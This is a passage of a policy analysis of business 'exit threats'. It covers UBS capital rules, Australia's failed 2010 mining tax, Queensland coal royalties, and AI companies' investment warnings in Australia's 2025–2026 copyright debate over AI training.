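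UBS's $16 billion seems to be the rise in its capital requirement, not the money it still has to find. The government's $20 billion for 100% cover includes about $2 billion from the regulations, so moving from 45% to 100% accounts for the other $18 billion. Moving to 90% should therefore take roughly $15 billion, or $17 billion with the regulations, both close to UBS's figure. UBS already holds more capital than the current rules require, and the government put the actual shortfall at about $9 billion for 100% cover. On the same assumptions, it would be nearer $6 billion for 90%.

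So far, UBS has won relatively little. With 90% cover, a $10 billion loss abroad would leave a hole of $1 billion instead of $5.5 billion. The regulator, the central bank and the International Monetary Fund all backed full cover, which made the industry's warnings easier to discount. UBS's threat is also unusually weak because most governments that fear losing a company want everything it brings, whereas if UBS moved to New York, Swiss taxpayers would no longer risk having to rescue it.

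### How much depends on the bankers?

Kevin Young's *Not by Structure Alone* (2015), an article on American finance, argues that a firm's prominence in the economy gives it advantages, but that agency, meaning what people do with those advantages, also matters. Agency clearly mattered in 2008. HSBC's refusal of state capital surprised British officials. Barclays, which depended much more on the British market, kept that option open until it had found private investors. Culpepper and Reinke think that without HSBC's lead, Barclays would have had to accept the government's money.

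However, agency achieved little without the right position. The chief executive of Wells Fargo protested directly to Paulson and still had to take the money. His bank's prominence may even have hurt him, because the plan needed healthy, famous banks to hide which of the others were weak. In Switzerland, UBS's prominence is the reason for the rule. Officials have agency too. The Bank of England's economists weakened the British banks' threats by arguing against them, although the banks' place in the economy had hardly changed.

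### What a disaster changes

After a bank fails, officials fear being blamed for another failure as well as for a slump. In the invented data-centre example, ministers gave up a rule worth 100 a year once they thought the chance of losing a project worth 300 was above one in three. If a disaster convinces them that the rule is worth 200, they will keep it until they think the chance is above two in three. The same threat then fails more often, even though the company's alternatives haven't changed.

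The British evidence for this is ambiguous, since the 2008 crisis also discredited the bankers and so reduced their instrumental power. Switzerland is a better test because UBS came out of the Credit Suisse collapse larger and with its lobbying power intact, yet still faces a stricter rule. AI regulators can point only to smaller incidents.

The fear is also narrow and fades. The Swiss bill targets the particular weakness that Credit Suisse exposed. In Britain, parliament in 2023 restored financial regulators' duty to consider the industry's international competitiveness, which it had removed after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. Switzerland had already been through this after it rescued UBS in 2008. It adopted capital rules that were strict by international standards,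 but in 2017 its regulator gave Credit Suisse relief from a change in how it had to value its subsidiaries. The bank collapsed six years later.

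## Why did Australia's mining tax fail?

In 2010, Australia's mining companies forced the government to abandon a new tax within nine weeks, and Kevin Rudd, the prime minister who had proposed it, lost his job during that time. Their success is surprising because a mining company cannot take an ore deposit abroad, so its threats to leave should be weaker than those of a bank or a technology company. Political scientists disagree about whether the companies won because of their power over the economy or their ability to persuade people.

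### A tax on profits above the normal return

Australia's minerals belong to the public, and the states charge companies royalties for mining them. A royalty is usually a share of the ore's sale value, so a company owes it even when the mine loses money, and it makes some mines not worth opening. *Bills Digest no. 27 2013–14* (Dale, Swoboda and colleagues, 2013), a briefing for members of parliament, describes the alternative, a tax on economic rent. Rent is the profit left after a company covers its costs and earns the return it would get in a competitive industry. In theory, taxing rent should not discourage investment, because a company that earns only that return pays nothing.

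Rudd's Labor government announced the Resource Super Profits Tax on 2 May 2010 and planned to start it in July 2012. According to the Australian Government's *2010‑11 Budget* (2010), it would take 40% of profits from resource projects, refund 40% of eligible costs and repay companies' state royalties. The tax would apply only to profits above a return equal to the interest rate on long-term government bonds, then about 6%. Part of the money would fund a cut in company tax from 30% to 28%.

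In this made-up example, a mine costs 1,000 to build and produces for one year. The figures leave out royalties and company tax.

| | Boom | Ordinary year | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales minus running costs | 1,300 | 1,060 | 900 |
| Profit after the cost of building | 300 | 60 | −100 |
| Profit above the normal return of 60 | 240 | 0 | −160 |
| Tax at 40% | 96 | 0 | refund of 64 |
| What the company ends up with | 204 | 60 | −36 |

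If a boom and a slump are equally likely, the company expects to make 100 without the tax and 84 with it. It earns less because it risks less. Its position is the same as if it owned 60% of the mine and had lent the other 400 to the government at 6%. But if the company doubts that a future government would pay the refund, its expected profit falls to 52, less than the 60 it could earn on government bonds, and it should not build. Whether the tax would deter investment therefore depended largely on whether companies trusted the refund.

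Many miners did not value the refund for losses. According to Mondaq's *Resource super profits tax and the federal budget*, some in the industry complained that it favoured expensive, low-margin projects over most mining ventures. The miners also objected that 6% was a low threshold for a "super" profit, and that the tax would apply to mines they had opened under the old rules. In *Resource Super Profits Tax*, the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery calculated a combined rate of 58% on super profits, since companies would pay 30% company tax on the 60% left after the new tax. The 58% rate was much easier to use in an advertisement than the refund.

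### From announcement to repeal

The Minerals Council of Australia, the main lobby for the large miners, led the campaign against the tax. The campaign ran for 53 days and cost A$22 million, according to The Conversation's *Hearts, minds and hip pockets*. *How Mitch Hooke Axed the Mining Tax and Climate Action* (Rudd, 2020) is a hostile account by the man the campaign helped to bring down. Rudd writes that the advertisements ran about 33 times a day on free-to-air television at their peak, and that the industry gave another A$1.9 million to the conservative parties. The companies had raised far more than they spent, A$90 million by Rudd's account and A$100 million by others. The government expected the tax to raise A$12 billion in its first two years, so the campaign cost the industry less than 0.2% of that amount.

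Money alone does not explain the result. Gilding, Merlot and colleagues (2012) report in *Media framing of the Resources Super Profits Tax* that the government had its own A$38 million advertising campaign, though it stopped the campaign early.

On 24 June, Labor MPs replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard. The tax was one reason, but Rudd had also shelved his plan for emissions trading in April, and his poll ratings had dropped. He says that Andrew Forrest, who ran the iron ore company Fortescue, had agreed to endorse the tax publicly, and that Gillard and the treasurer, Wayne Swan, moved against Rudd the next day.

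Gillard suspended the government's advertisements, the miners suspended theirs, and the two sides negotiated in private. On 1 July she signed an agreement with the three largest companies, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata. The new Minerals Resource Rent Tax covered only iron ore and coal. Its rate was 30%, which an allowance for the miners' expertise reduced to 22.5%. Companies could carry losses forward, increased each year by the bond rate plus seven percentage points, but the government would no longer refund them. The Labor senators' *Dissenting Report by Government Senators* (Parliament of Australia) points out that Fortescue had itself asked for the refunds to be removed, which suggests the company had little faith in them.

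The costliest change in the agreement let companies deduct the current market value of their existing mines, rather than what they had spent on them. If a company had spent A$1 billion on a mine that was now worth A$5 billion because ore prices had risen, it could deduct the A$5 billion. That value already included the extra profit the mine was expected to earn, so the deduction removed most of the profit the government wanted to tax. The economist Richard Denniss called this "an incredibly generous gift" to the miners. The three companies told a Senate inquiry that they held about A$33 billion in tax deductions beyond what they already expected to use, which they could use if profits rose.

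Dale and colleagues trace how the forecasts shrank:

| Date of forecast | Expected revenue, 2012–13 (A$ billion) | Expected revenue, 2013–14 (A$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 (original tax) | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| November 2011 (new tax) | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| May 2012 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| October 2012 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| May 2013 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

By July 2014 the tax had raised A$340 million after refunds, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax* (2014). Receipts were low partly because commodity prices had fallen. Receipts from a tax of this kind also always start low, because companies first recover their investment. The conservative Coalition won the 2013 election after promising to abolish the tax. Its first repeal bill did not become law, so it introduced an identical one in June 2014, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 1 2014–15*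 (2014). Parliament repealed the tax that September.

### What could the miners withhold?

The companies could not credibly threaten to close profitable mines. They had already paid for the railways, ports and pits, and a tax on profits would still have left them with some profit. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain, in which a government can demand a larger share once companies have made their investment.

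Mining companies could hold back investment in new mines, expansions and exploration, and some did. In May 2010 Fortescue put iron ore projects worth about A$17 billion on hold, and in June Xstrata suspended A$586 million of spending in Queensland. Companies that also had deposits on other continents could invest there instead.

But delay was expensive for mining companies because Chinese steelmakers were paying very high prices, Western Australia's iron ore was among the cheapest in the world to produce, and any company that waited would lose customers to its rivals. Fortescue went ahead with its Solomon iron ore mine while it was challenging even the weaker tax in the High Court, a case it lost.

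Dale and colleagues found that mining companies' capital spending did not fall after the announcement. It fell after the weaker tax took effect in 2012, when the investment boom was ending anyway. The value of coal projects, including those that companies were only considering, rose overall between 2009 and 2013. The value of metal ore projects dipped after the tax began and then recovered. In the Fraser Institute's survey of mining executives, Western Australia and Queensland became more attractive relative to other places over the same years.

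These figures can't show what the original tax would have done, because it never took effect. But they are evidence against the Minerals Council's claim that the argument over the tax had damaged Australia's reputation among investors.

Companies also kept making the threat after they had won. *Resource Rents, Taxation, and Political Economy in Australia* (Lloyd 2012) records that BHP's chairman, Jacques Nasser, warned in May 2012 that the company could take its investment elsewhere, citing industrial relations as well as tax. That August BHP shelved a huge expansion of its Olympic Dam mine in South Australia, blaming weaker prices and rising costs. The tax did not cover the copper and uranium that the mine produces.

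### Did the threat work on ministers or on voters?

Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor, whose work on British bank rules also stressed officials' beliefs, think an industry's place in the economy does not determine policy by itself. A company has to convince the government that it will cut investment, and the government has to judge whether the cuts would eliminate jobs. Bell and Hindmoor repeat this argument in *Business Politics is Usually About Attempts to Exert Influence Rather Than Power* (2024) and apply it to the mining tax. Rudd's ministers were unconvinced, so the companies took their case to voters. Support for the tax fell sharply, especially in Western Australia and Queensland, and Queensland had many marginal seats.

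Bell and Hindmoor classify the advertising as instrumental power, which companies seldom use so openly. In 2021 Bell and Hindmoor interviewed 25 people who handle government relations for large Australian firms, and most described their work as patient, private persuasion. One called a public campaign "hitting the nuclear button", because it destroys relationships that took years to build. The miners began their campaign within days of the government announcing the main features of the tax and offering to consult only on the details.

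In their reply, *The Political Power of Big Business*, Marsh and Chris Lewis (2014) objected that Bell and Hindmoor had read Lindblom only in part and so had only partly explained the case. As Marsh and colleagues summarise him, Lindblom thought business drew its power from its position in the economy and its capacity to manipulate what citizens want. On this reading, Lindblom's theory already predicts a campaign that turns voters against a tax, so no new theory of ideas is needed to explain it.

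Marsh and Lewis also put more weight on the ability of large companies to move money between projects and threaten an investment strike, though they accept that miners are less able to do this than other industries. They add that the resources Lindblom credited to governments help only a government that negotiates competently, and that Rudd's did not.

Bell and Hindmoor (2014), in *The Politics of Australia's Mining Tax*, answered objections about both the theory and the case, and in their 2024 article they still deny that structural power works automatically. Marsh and colleagues object that if an industry's position has an effect only through what people think of it, it is hard to see how that position could shape a minister's choices without the minister noticing.

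Marsh and Lewis largely accept Bell and Hindmoor's account of what happened and disagree mainly about how to classify it. The classification matters in practice. If beliefs decide the outcome, a government can win by making a better case, but if the companies' flexibility to invest elsewhere does, it has to change their alternatives. The timing favours Bell and Hindmoor's emphasis on beliefs. The companies had the same mines and the same foreign options on 2 May as on 24 June, while public support for the tax collapsed in between. However, the industry's size explains why voters took its warning seriously, since the same campaign by a small industry would not have frightened them.

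Other researchers doubt that the government was as clumsy as this debate implies. Peters (2016) argues in *Governing in a trust deficit* that a fall in public trust restricts a government much more than an equal fall restricts a company, which can go on making money while people distrust it. He also argues that governments find lost trust harder to recover. On his account, even a more skilful government would have struggled, though critics who blame Labor for failing to consult have a point.

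### Why small miners joined in

The government expected small exploration companies to support the tax because it would pay part of their costs, but most opposed it. *The power of hope* (Gilding et al., 2016), based on interviews with 18 people in the industry, found that industry leaders had built a common front within days. They appealed to small companies' hope of extraordinary returns, while the Treasury had assumed in its advice that these companies would weigh their likely gains and losses.

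Suppose an explorer spends 10 on a one-in-twenty chance of a deposit worth 400. Ignoring the allowance, a 40% tax that refunds the same share of spending leaves it risking 6 for a one-in-twenty chance of 240. The payoff is still 40 times the stake. But people who put their savings into a tiny exploration company mostly do it for the chance of making 400, and the tax takes 160 of that. Start-ups exempt from an AI safety law might similarly oppose it because they hope to outgrow the exemption.

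Small and mid-sized miners also had more arguments reported in newspapers than any other group. Gilding and colleagues collected 331 stories from nine newspapers between 23 April and 24 June 2010 and coded every attributed argument for or against the tax. They found 753 arguments, 70% of them against. Small and mid-sized miners made 164, compared with 135 from big miners and 140 from Labor and other left-wing parties. The most common argument was that the tax would hurt investment in mining. Arguments about fairness, the government's own framing of the tax, made up 16%.

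The study counts what newspapers printed, so it cannot show what readers believed, and it leaves out television, where the industry spent much of its money. Still, it shows that the exit threat reached the public mostly as a prediction about the national economy, which voters could not easily check.

### How much was structural?

The government clearly wanted this tax. It had put the revenue in its budget and was paying for advertisements to defend it. Officials had not raised the danger to investment before the industry did. Instead, they predicted in the budget that replacing the effect of royalties would increase mining investment. So the government showed no anticipatory restraint when it announced the tax.

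The most valuable concession in the final deal went to existing mines, which could not leave. If ministers had mainly feared losing new mines, the cheapest response would have been to tax new investment lightly, and the deal did let companies write it off immediately. Structural power can explain the concession to existing mines only if taxing them would have made investors worry about how new ones would be treated. The miners argued this, and it is plausible, but a concession worth so many billions looks more like a way to end the campaign before an election. Comparing companies doesn't settle the question, because the three that negotiated had both the best foreign alternatives and the most money for lobbying.

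No similar country shows what would have happened without the advertisements, so the best evidence is the sequence of events. Ministers resisted the investment warnings for seven weeks and gave way when their party feared losing its seats. Campaigning therefore accounts for most of the defeat. The campaign's main argument relied on the companies' control of future investment, and it became more believable when Fortescue and Xstrata suspended projects.

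The defeat may have restrained governments in a different way, by making them fear a similar campaign. In July 2010 the head of a multinational mining company, speaking in London, warned other governments about what had happened in Australia. The Minerals Council later threatened to advertise against a possible windfall tax on coal exports, according to *BHP and Rio Tinto-funded advocacy continues to subvert democracy*, a statement by the shareholder campaign group ACCR. A minister who dropped a tax for fear of such advertising would be yielding in advance to instrumental power, even if no mine was at risk. An opinion writer in The New Daily (2025) argues that the lobby is now weak and that Albanese's ministers favour the industry because they want to.

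### Queensland's coal royalties

In June 2022, Queensland's Labor government raised its coal royalties while coal prices were near record levels. It added rates of 20%, 30% and 40% on the parts of the price above A$175, A$225 and A$300 a tonne. At a price of A$500 a tonne, the royalty rose from about A$66 to about A$130 a tonne. Industry groups ran a long advertising campaign, and BHP said it would make no more growth investments in Queensland under those terms.

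The state collected more than A$15 billion in coal royalties in the first year. In 2023, BHP and its partner agreed to sell two of their mines there to Whitehaven, an Australian company, for up to US$4.1 billion, so another investor was willing to pay a high price even with the new rates in force. But the warnings had some basis. In September 2025, after prices had fallen, BHP's joint venture said it would mothball a mine and cut about 750 jobs, blaming both the royalties and the market. At a coal price of A$280 a tonne, the new rates cost a company about A$11 a tonne more than the old ones. Nobody knows how many expansions the state lost.

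By the standards of the economists who designed the 2010 tax, Queensland's tax is worse, because it takes a share of sales even from a mine that is losing money. But it had political advantages. It was an increase to an existing charge and took effect ten days after the government announced it, while Rudd left 26 months between announcing his tax and starting it. The next state election was more than two years away, and Queensland has no upper house to block a majority government. Miners also had limited alternatives, because Australia, mainly Queensland, supplies about half of the world's seaborne steelmaking coal. Before the 2024 election, the conservative opposition promised to keep the rates. It won and left them in place in its first budget.

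## What have AI companies threatened to withhold, and what happened next?

BHP could threaten Queensland only by withholding investment in new mines. An AI company can also block access to a product within a day, though a working data centre is nearly as hard to move as a mine. Companies often don't specify in public warnings what they would withhold, which determines who would be hurt.

### What can leave, and who would lose?

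| Asset | How easily the company can put it elsewhere | Who loses if it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Training centre | Easily before construction, since it needs power, chips and the legal right to use data, but no users nearby | Builders, suppliers and the region; people who use the finished model notice nothing |
| Inference centre | Less easily, because some customers want their data to stay in the country | Those customers, and the company that sells to them |
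| Office | A sales office easily; a research laboratory only if its staff will move | Staff and nearby universities; the company too, if researchers stay behind |
| Product | Within days, by blocking it in one country | Its users, and the company, which gives up their revenue |
| Access to models | Within days, and the company's own government can also cut it | Every business and agency that has built on the model |

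A developer can train a model in Texas and sell it in Perth, so a training centre can go wherever the terms are best. Australians disagree about what a host would gain from one. *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026), in The Queenslander, quotes the opposition frontbencher James Paterson, who thinks Australia could miss out on national security benefits, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who sees "absolutely no benefit" of that kind. Hosting would also give a safety regulator direct authority over the machines on which a company makes its models, which no market-access rule provides. A safety regulator would therefore most like to host training centres, which are also the asset a company can most easily build somewhere else.

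Distance gives AI companies little reason to keep an inference centre near its users. A signal takes at least 0.12 seconds to travel by fibre from Sydney to Oregon and back, which matters in a live voice call but hardly at all for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. Rules about where data may go are a stronger reason to keep a centre local. When Anthropic announced its Sydney office in March 2026, it listed local computing capacity among the most consistent requests from Australian companies and agencies, according to a press release that the Australian Treasury (2026) attached to a briefing. The office itself would be easy to close. Besides a country head, Anthropic was recruiting for public affairs, data-centre engagement and corporate sales.

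### Two warnings from 2023

In May 2023, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this blackmail. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU passed the Act in 2024, with duties on developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. It had also been privately lobbying officials for lighter duties, which cost much less than giving up a market of about 450 million people.

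In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which required the largest platforms to pay publishers for news. Meta had threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram there, and in August it began doing so. The law applied only to platforms that carried news, so removing it was both a protest and the cheapest way to comply. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what its users saw. A year later, researchers at Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory found that Canadian news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two platforms, while early traffic data showed Canadians using Facebook about as much as before. Google had made the same threat, but news matters more to a search engine, and in November 2023 Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

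Both episodes involved products, not investment. In each case, the company's own losses explain the outcome better than how strongly it worded its threat.

### Threat, obstacle or offer?

A company that warns about a law may be describing a legal obstacle, meaning that the law forbids an activity or makes it too risky, and the company would stay away even if it had no hope of changing the law. It may instead be making an exit threat, in which it will take away something the country has, or would otherwise get, unless the government gives way. Or it may be offering something extra in return for a change to the law, which leaves the country no worse off if the government refuses.

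Altman described an obstacle, but Breton took his words as a threat. A government can check an obstacle by asking lawyers what the law forbids. To judge a threat, it has to know what the company would do if refused, which the company has good reason to hide. To judge an offer, it can weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of the requested change.

According to the Treasury briefing, developing AI in Australia with protected works generally requires the owners' permission. A developer that trains abroad does its copying under another country's law, so the rule can influence where a company trains its models, much as the bank levy was a factor in where HSBC kept its headquarters. It has far less effect on a data centre that runs a finished model.

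### Australia rules out an exception

The Australian dispute began in July 2025, when Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, asked for a text and data mining exception to copyright law. The exception would let developers train AI on protected works without permission. Farquhar said "fixing this one thing" could unlock billions of dollars in foreign investment, according to Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia’s copyright laws*. A few weeks later the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea in an interim report.

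Creators organised quickly. According to The Music, musicians told a Senate committee that the commission had never asked for their views. Annabelle Herd, who runs the record industry's association, described the reasoning behind the proposal as "we may as well legalise theft".

OpenAI then weakened the industry's case. At a conference in Sydney in October 2025, an interviewer asked its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, whether Australia would lose data centres if it kept its copyright law. He said OpenAI's models were "going to be in Australia, one way or the other", according to Digital Watch's *Lehane backs OpenAI’s Australia presence as AI copyright debate heats up*. Capital Brief reported that he also committed the company to working with the government on AI infrastructure whether or not the law changed.

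On 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* quotes her as saying there were "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI". Investors did not visibly punish the decision. Soon afterwards, a senior OpenAI executive said the company wanted to "build alongside Australia" (Capital Brief's *OpenAI wants to 'build alongside Australia' as it signals local expansion*). Before the end of the year, OpenAI had signed up as the first major customer of an A$7 billion data centre planned by the Australian company NextDC.

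This is evidence against the claim that Australia had to change its law to attract data centres, though it is weaker evidence about data centres used to train AI. The companies may also have expected the government to reconsider, since Rowland immediately reopened consultation on other copyright changes. In December the Productivity Commission itself retreated, and its final report recommended that the government "wait, monitor, and review", as the law firm Ashurst put it in *AI and Copyright*.

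### "Contingent on clarity of copyright settings"

Anthropic was less public than Farquhar. It made none of the 57 submissions to the attorney-general's consultation, but it discussed copyright directly with officials who were also seeking its investment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) wrote a brief preparing Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Delhi that February. The department listed major investment among the government's aims and told Charlton to find out how copyright affected the company and what alternatives had been explored "outside the Copyright Act".

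In March Anthropic told the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that it was bringing staff who worked on copyright and data centres to Canberra, and asked who would like to meet them. A senior official replied that he would welcome a meeting on copyright, according to emails the department later released. The submissions to the consultation do not mention this contact.

Amodei met the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, on 1 April. The Treasury's note for the meeting, released in July under freedom of information law, put the proposed investment at US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) and described it as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). Officials wrote those words as a prediction of what the company would say. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright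 Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the passage as beginning "Anthropic will raise" and adds that, according to the officials, Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to training, "particularly copyright reform". Yet Anthropic's email requesting the meeting mentions safety, national security and computing capacity, but not copyright. The company may have raised copyright by phone or with other officials, but the documents don't show how bluntly it did so.

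According to the note, Anthropic wanted certainty about what it would owe and did not ask for an exemption. Its concern included a "long tail" of small rights holders whom it could not easily identify or license one by one. Developers can't budget for claims from such rights holders as they can for a licence fee. A 2025 settlement explains the concern. Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 for each of 500,000 titles, to settle an American class action over pirated books. The court had found that training on lawfully acquired books was legal and that using pirated copies was not.

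The Treasury passed the warning on to Chalmers and advised him to refer Amodei to the attorney-general's department and to encourage Anthropic to negotiate licences with large rights holders under existing law. It also disputed the company's claim that American law on AI training was settled, noting that 81 lawsuits were under way in the United States and that the White House wanted the courts to decide. The officials checked the company's argument before weighing its threat, as the Bank of England's economists did when banks warned about capital.

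An *Australian Financial Review* article attached to the briefing said that the global technology industry was privately warning that the "investment window" could close within 18 months. The government could not check this, because only the companies know whether such a deadline exists. It did know that Anthropic had other reasons to come to Australia. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) records that cheap renewable energy attracted the company, and that Australia was high on its list of places to build outside the United States.

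### The alleged deal and the leaked options

In late June 2026 an informant contacted David Pocock, an independent senator from Canberra. On 1 July Pocock told the Senate that ministers were considering a copyright exemption in return for at least A$50 billion of data centres and a A$350 million-a-year fund for creators. He called this "the ultimate dirty deal". The government said his claims were inaccurate and that it had no plans to weaken copyright. *The Australian Financial Review* then reported that Anthropic was pushing for something similar, while industry and government sources played the idea down to Guardian Australia.

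Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on AI safety, had publicly proposed a trade of this kind about a week earlier. In The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), the charity's chief executive argued that copyright was a "time-sensitive blocker" and suggested a permit for AI training alongside a fund for creators. The government could also attach safety conditions to the permit, but only if companies wanted to train in Australia enough to accept them.

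Pocock's figures come from one unnamed informant. If they are right, the fund would have cost the companies about 0.7% of the data-centre investment each year. That would suggest the companies could afford to pay for Australian works and mainly wanted to avoid negotiating with every owner.

Guardian Australia reported that ministers were split, with Charlton and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, keenest on the investment, while Rowland and the arts minister, Tony Burke, wanted to protect creators. Their positions apparently depended on whom their departments served. In his July speech, Albanese resisted calls to weaken copyright.

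On 15 September Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation paper titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options:

- AI companies could train on any Australian material that its owner had not protected, once they had signed financial deals with enough rights companies.
- AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which could also grant access to work by people in the same industry who were not their members.

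Under both, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work. Pocock said this "flips the protection on copyright". Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal spokesperson, called it a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

Cash's description fits the opt-out but leaves out the payment. Under an ordinary exception, developers would owe nothing, but both options required them to make deals with someone. The options were also only partly new. According to the Treasury, the earlier consultation had already included two licensing schemes that would let developers use works without asking each owner, provided they paid. That consultation ran from October to December 2025, before the note about the US$15 billion. The September paper added training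 by default, which creators would have to opt out of.

Offers of investment may have caused that shift, and the paper listed "certainty for all stakeholders", including AI companies, among its principles. But a government that sincerely wanted to solve the problem of untraceable owners could have chosen much the same design. Because the companies were lobbying and offering investment at the same time, the timing also doesn't show whether instrumental or structural power was at work.

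### What did OpenAI actually threaten?

In the same week, *The Australian* published an interview with Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy. Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) quotes her saying OpenAI would not be able to build a training centre "if the copyright law is as it exists". She said the company wasn't ready to discuss one until it got past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers".

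*The Australian* presented this as an ultimatum in which the government had to dilute creators' rights or OpenAI would refuse to talk about renewable energy. Her quoted words concerned only a training centre, and she did not say that OpenAI would abandon Australia, cancel the NextDC deal, close its office or stop selling to Australians. Her position is compatible with what Lehane said a year earlier about running models in Australia, since she was talking about training them there.

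OpenAI had never promised Australia a training centre, so refusing to build one would take nothing away. O'Leary's statement mostly described a legal obstacle and implied a conditional offer. Developers could get past the obstacle by buying licences, because the law allows training on licensed works. The music licensing body APRA AMCOS told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked for an Australian licence in four years. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, responded to O'Leary, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." A collecting society can license a large share of commercial music in one contract, but nobody can do the same for every blog, manual and photograph online, so the companies' complaint is much stronger for that material than for songs.

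The strongest argument for changing the law is that keeping it may not help creators either. The law firm Mallesons points out that if developers train models in other countries, they will use much of the same content there, probably without paying. The Australian rule would then affect only where the copying happens. A safety rule that covered only models trained inside the country would have the same weakness.

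Walsh, by contrast, doubted that the companies would spend much on training in Australia. He called the country "quite a cheap place to lobby for change" because its digital laws set precedents abroad. If he is right, the companies promised training centres partly to win a rule that other governments might copy, and the government risked granting the rule without getting the centres.

### Anthropic signs a lease anyway

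On 16 September news broke that Anthropic had signed the lease for the Queensland campus, although Parliament had not changed the copyright law. The *Financial Review* article in the Treasury's briefing had described the need for copyright reform as one of the obstacles to the company's data centres in Australia, and had mentioned both running and training models. *Information Age* expected the company to run Claude at the campus but not to train models there unless the law changed.

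The copyright obstacle did not stop a very large inference centre, whatever its effect on training. But the lease doesn't prove that the warning about the US$15 billion was a bluff. The officials' sentence was about "AI model development capability and associated infrastructure", and the company may still be holding back the development part. Nobody has said publicly whether the lease counts towards the US$15 billion. Anthropic may also have signed partly because it expected a more favourable law by the time the campus opened.

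Before the Queensland project, Anthropic had been building its own data centres only in the United States and had bought space in other companies' buildings elsewhere. The Singaporean developer Zerra DC will own the Queensland campus and lease to Anthropic, so once it is built, Zerra will have more money tied up in it than Anthropic will. How much bargaining power the government gains over Anthropic depends on how long the lease runs and what it would cost to break, and the companies have not published those terms.

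### How British creators stopped a similar plan

The British government had already consulted on its preferred option, a copyright exception that would allow commercial AI training unless owners opted out. Stan (2026) reports in *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia* that only 3% of more than 10,000 respondents supported it. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion, but ministers could see from the responses who would campaign against them.

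The film director Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, led the opposition in parliament. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, a former AI executive, organised two protests. More than 1,000 musicians backed his silent album, and 10,000 writers put their names to a book of blank pages. Paul McCartney and Elton John also joined the opposition, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option and would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would serve the economy and citizens.

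OpenAI had also attacked the British plan. It argued that if copyright owners could easily and collectively refuse the use of their work, most protected data would become unavailable and only the richest companies would have enough to train on. It also objected to the transparency duties. Woollacott reports in *OpenAI woos UK government amid consultation on AI training and copyright* that the minister Chris Bryant had promised to go ahead only if creators ended up with more control and more pay. The compromise had few defenders, since it angered musicians and did not satisfy a leading developer. Antony Walker of the trade group techUK complained that rights holders had been effective at "shouting down the debate".

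Britain had published its proposal and invited anyone to respond, whereas Australia consulted a selected reference group in confidence. Creators outside that group learned about the opt-out from a leak, a year after they thought they had won. In May, 18 media and creative organisations, including News Corp and Nine Entertainment, had already jointly opposed reopening the question. Anna Funder, the author of *Stasiland*, had introduced herself to reporters at Parliament House as a "victim of crime". Jennifer Mills, who chairs the Australian Society of Authors, said that writers earned an average of A$18,000 a year from their work. The Greens, Pocock and the opposition's legal spokesperson all supported the creators.

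The British campaigners then lobbied the Australian government directly. Kidron warned Albanese not to "squander his reputation", and in October all 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter urging Australia to drop the opt-out (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026)).

Creators in both countries had an advantage that safety campaigners usually lack, because the law already protected them and the companies had to persuade the government to change it. Campaigners who want a new testing duty have to persuade the government to act, and delay benefits the companies.

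### The position in December 2026

Australia's copyright law had not changed by early December. On 24 November, parliament's joint select committee on AI tabled its final report. The committee supported data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, with computing capacity reserved for domestic use and conditions on companies that train there (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). In recommendation 31, it asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. The music body's response to the committee was titled *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*. Bansal (2026) notes in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the report does not explain how payment would work, and that the committee is trying to strengthen copyright while keeping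 Australia attractive to AI investors. She expects draft legislation in early 2027.

The courts may decide the matter before the government does. On 20 November the firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out a tension between the two routes, since a payment scheme assumes that training may go ahead if the developer pays, while claimants in a class action would argue that the developer needed consent. Even an investigation adds to the uncertainty about liability that Anthropic wanted the government to remove, so it could make a quick settlement more valuable to the companies. But the claimants would probably have to show that some copying took place in Australia, which is difficult if the training happened abroad.

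### When Washington cut the supply

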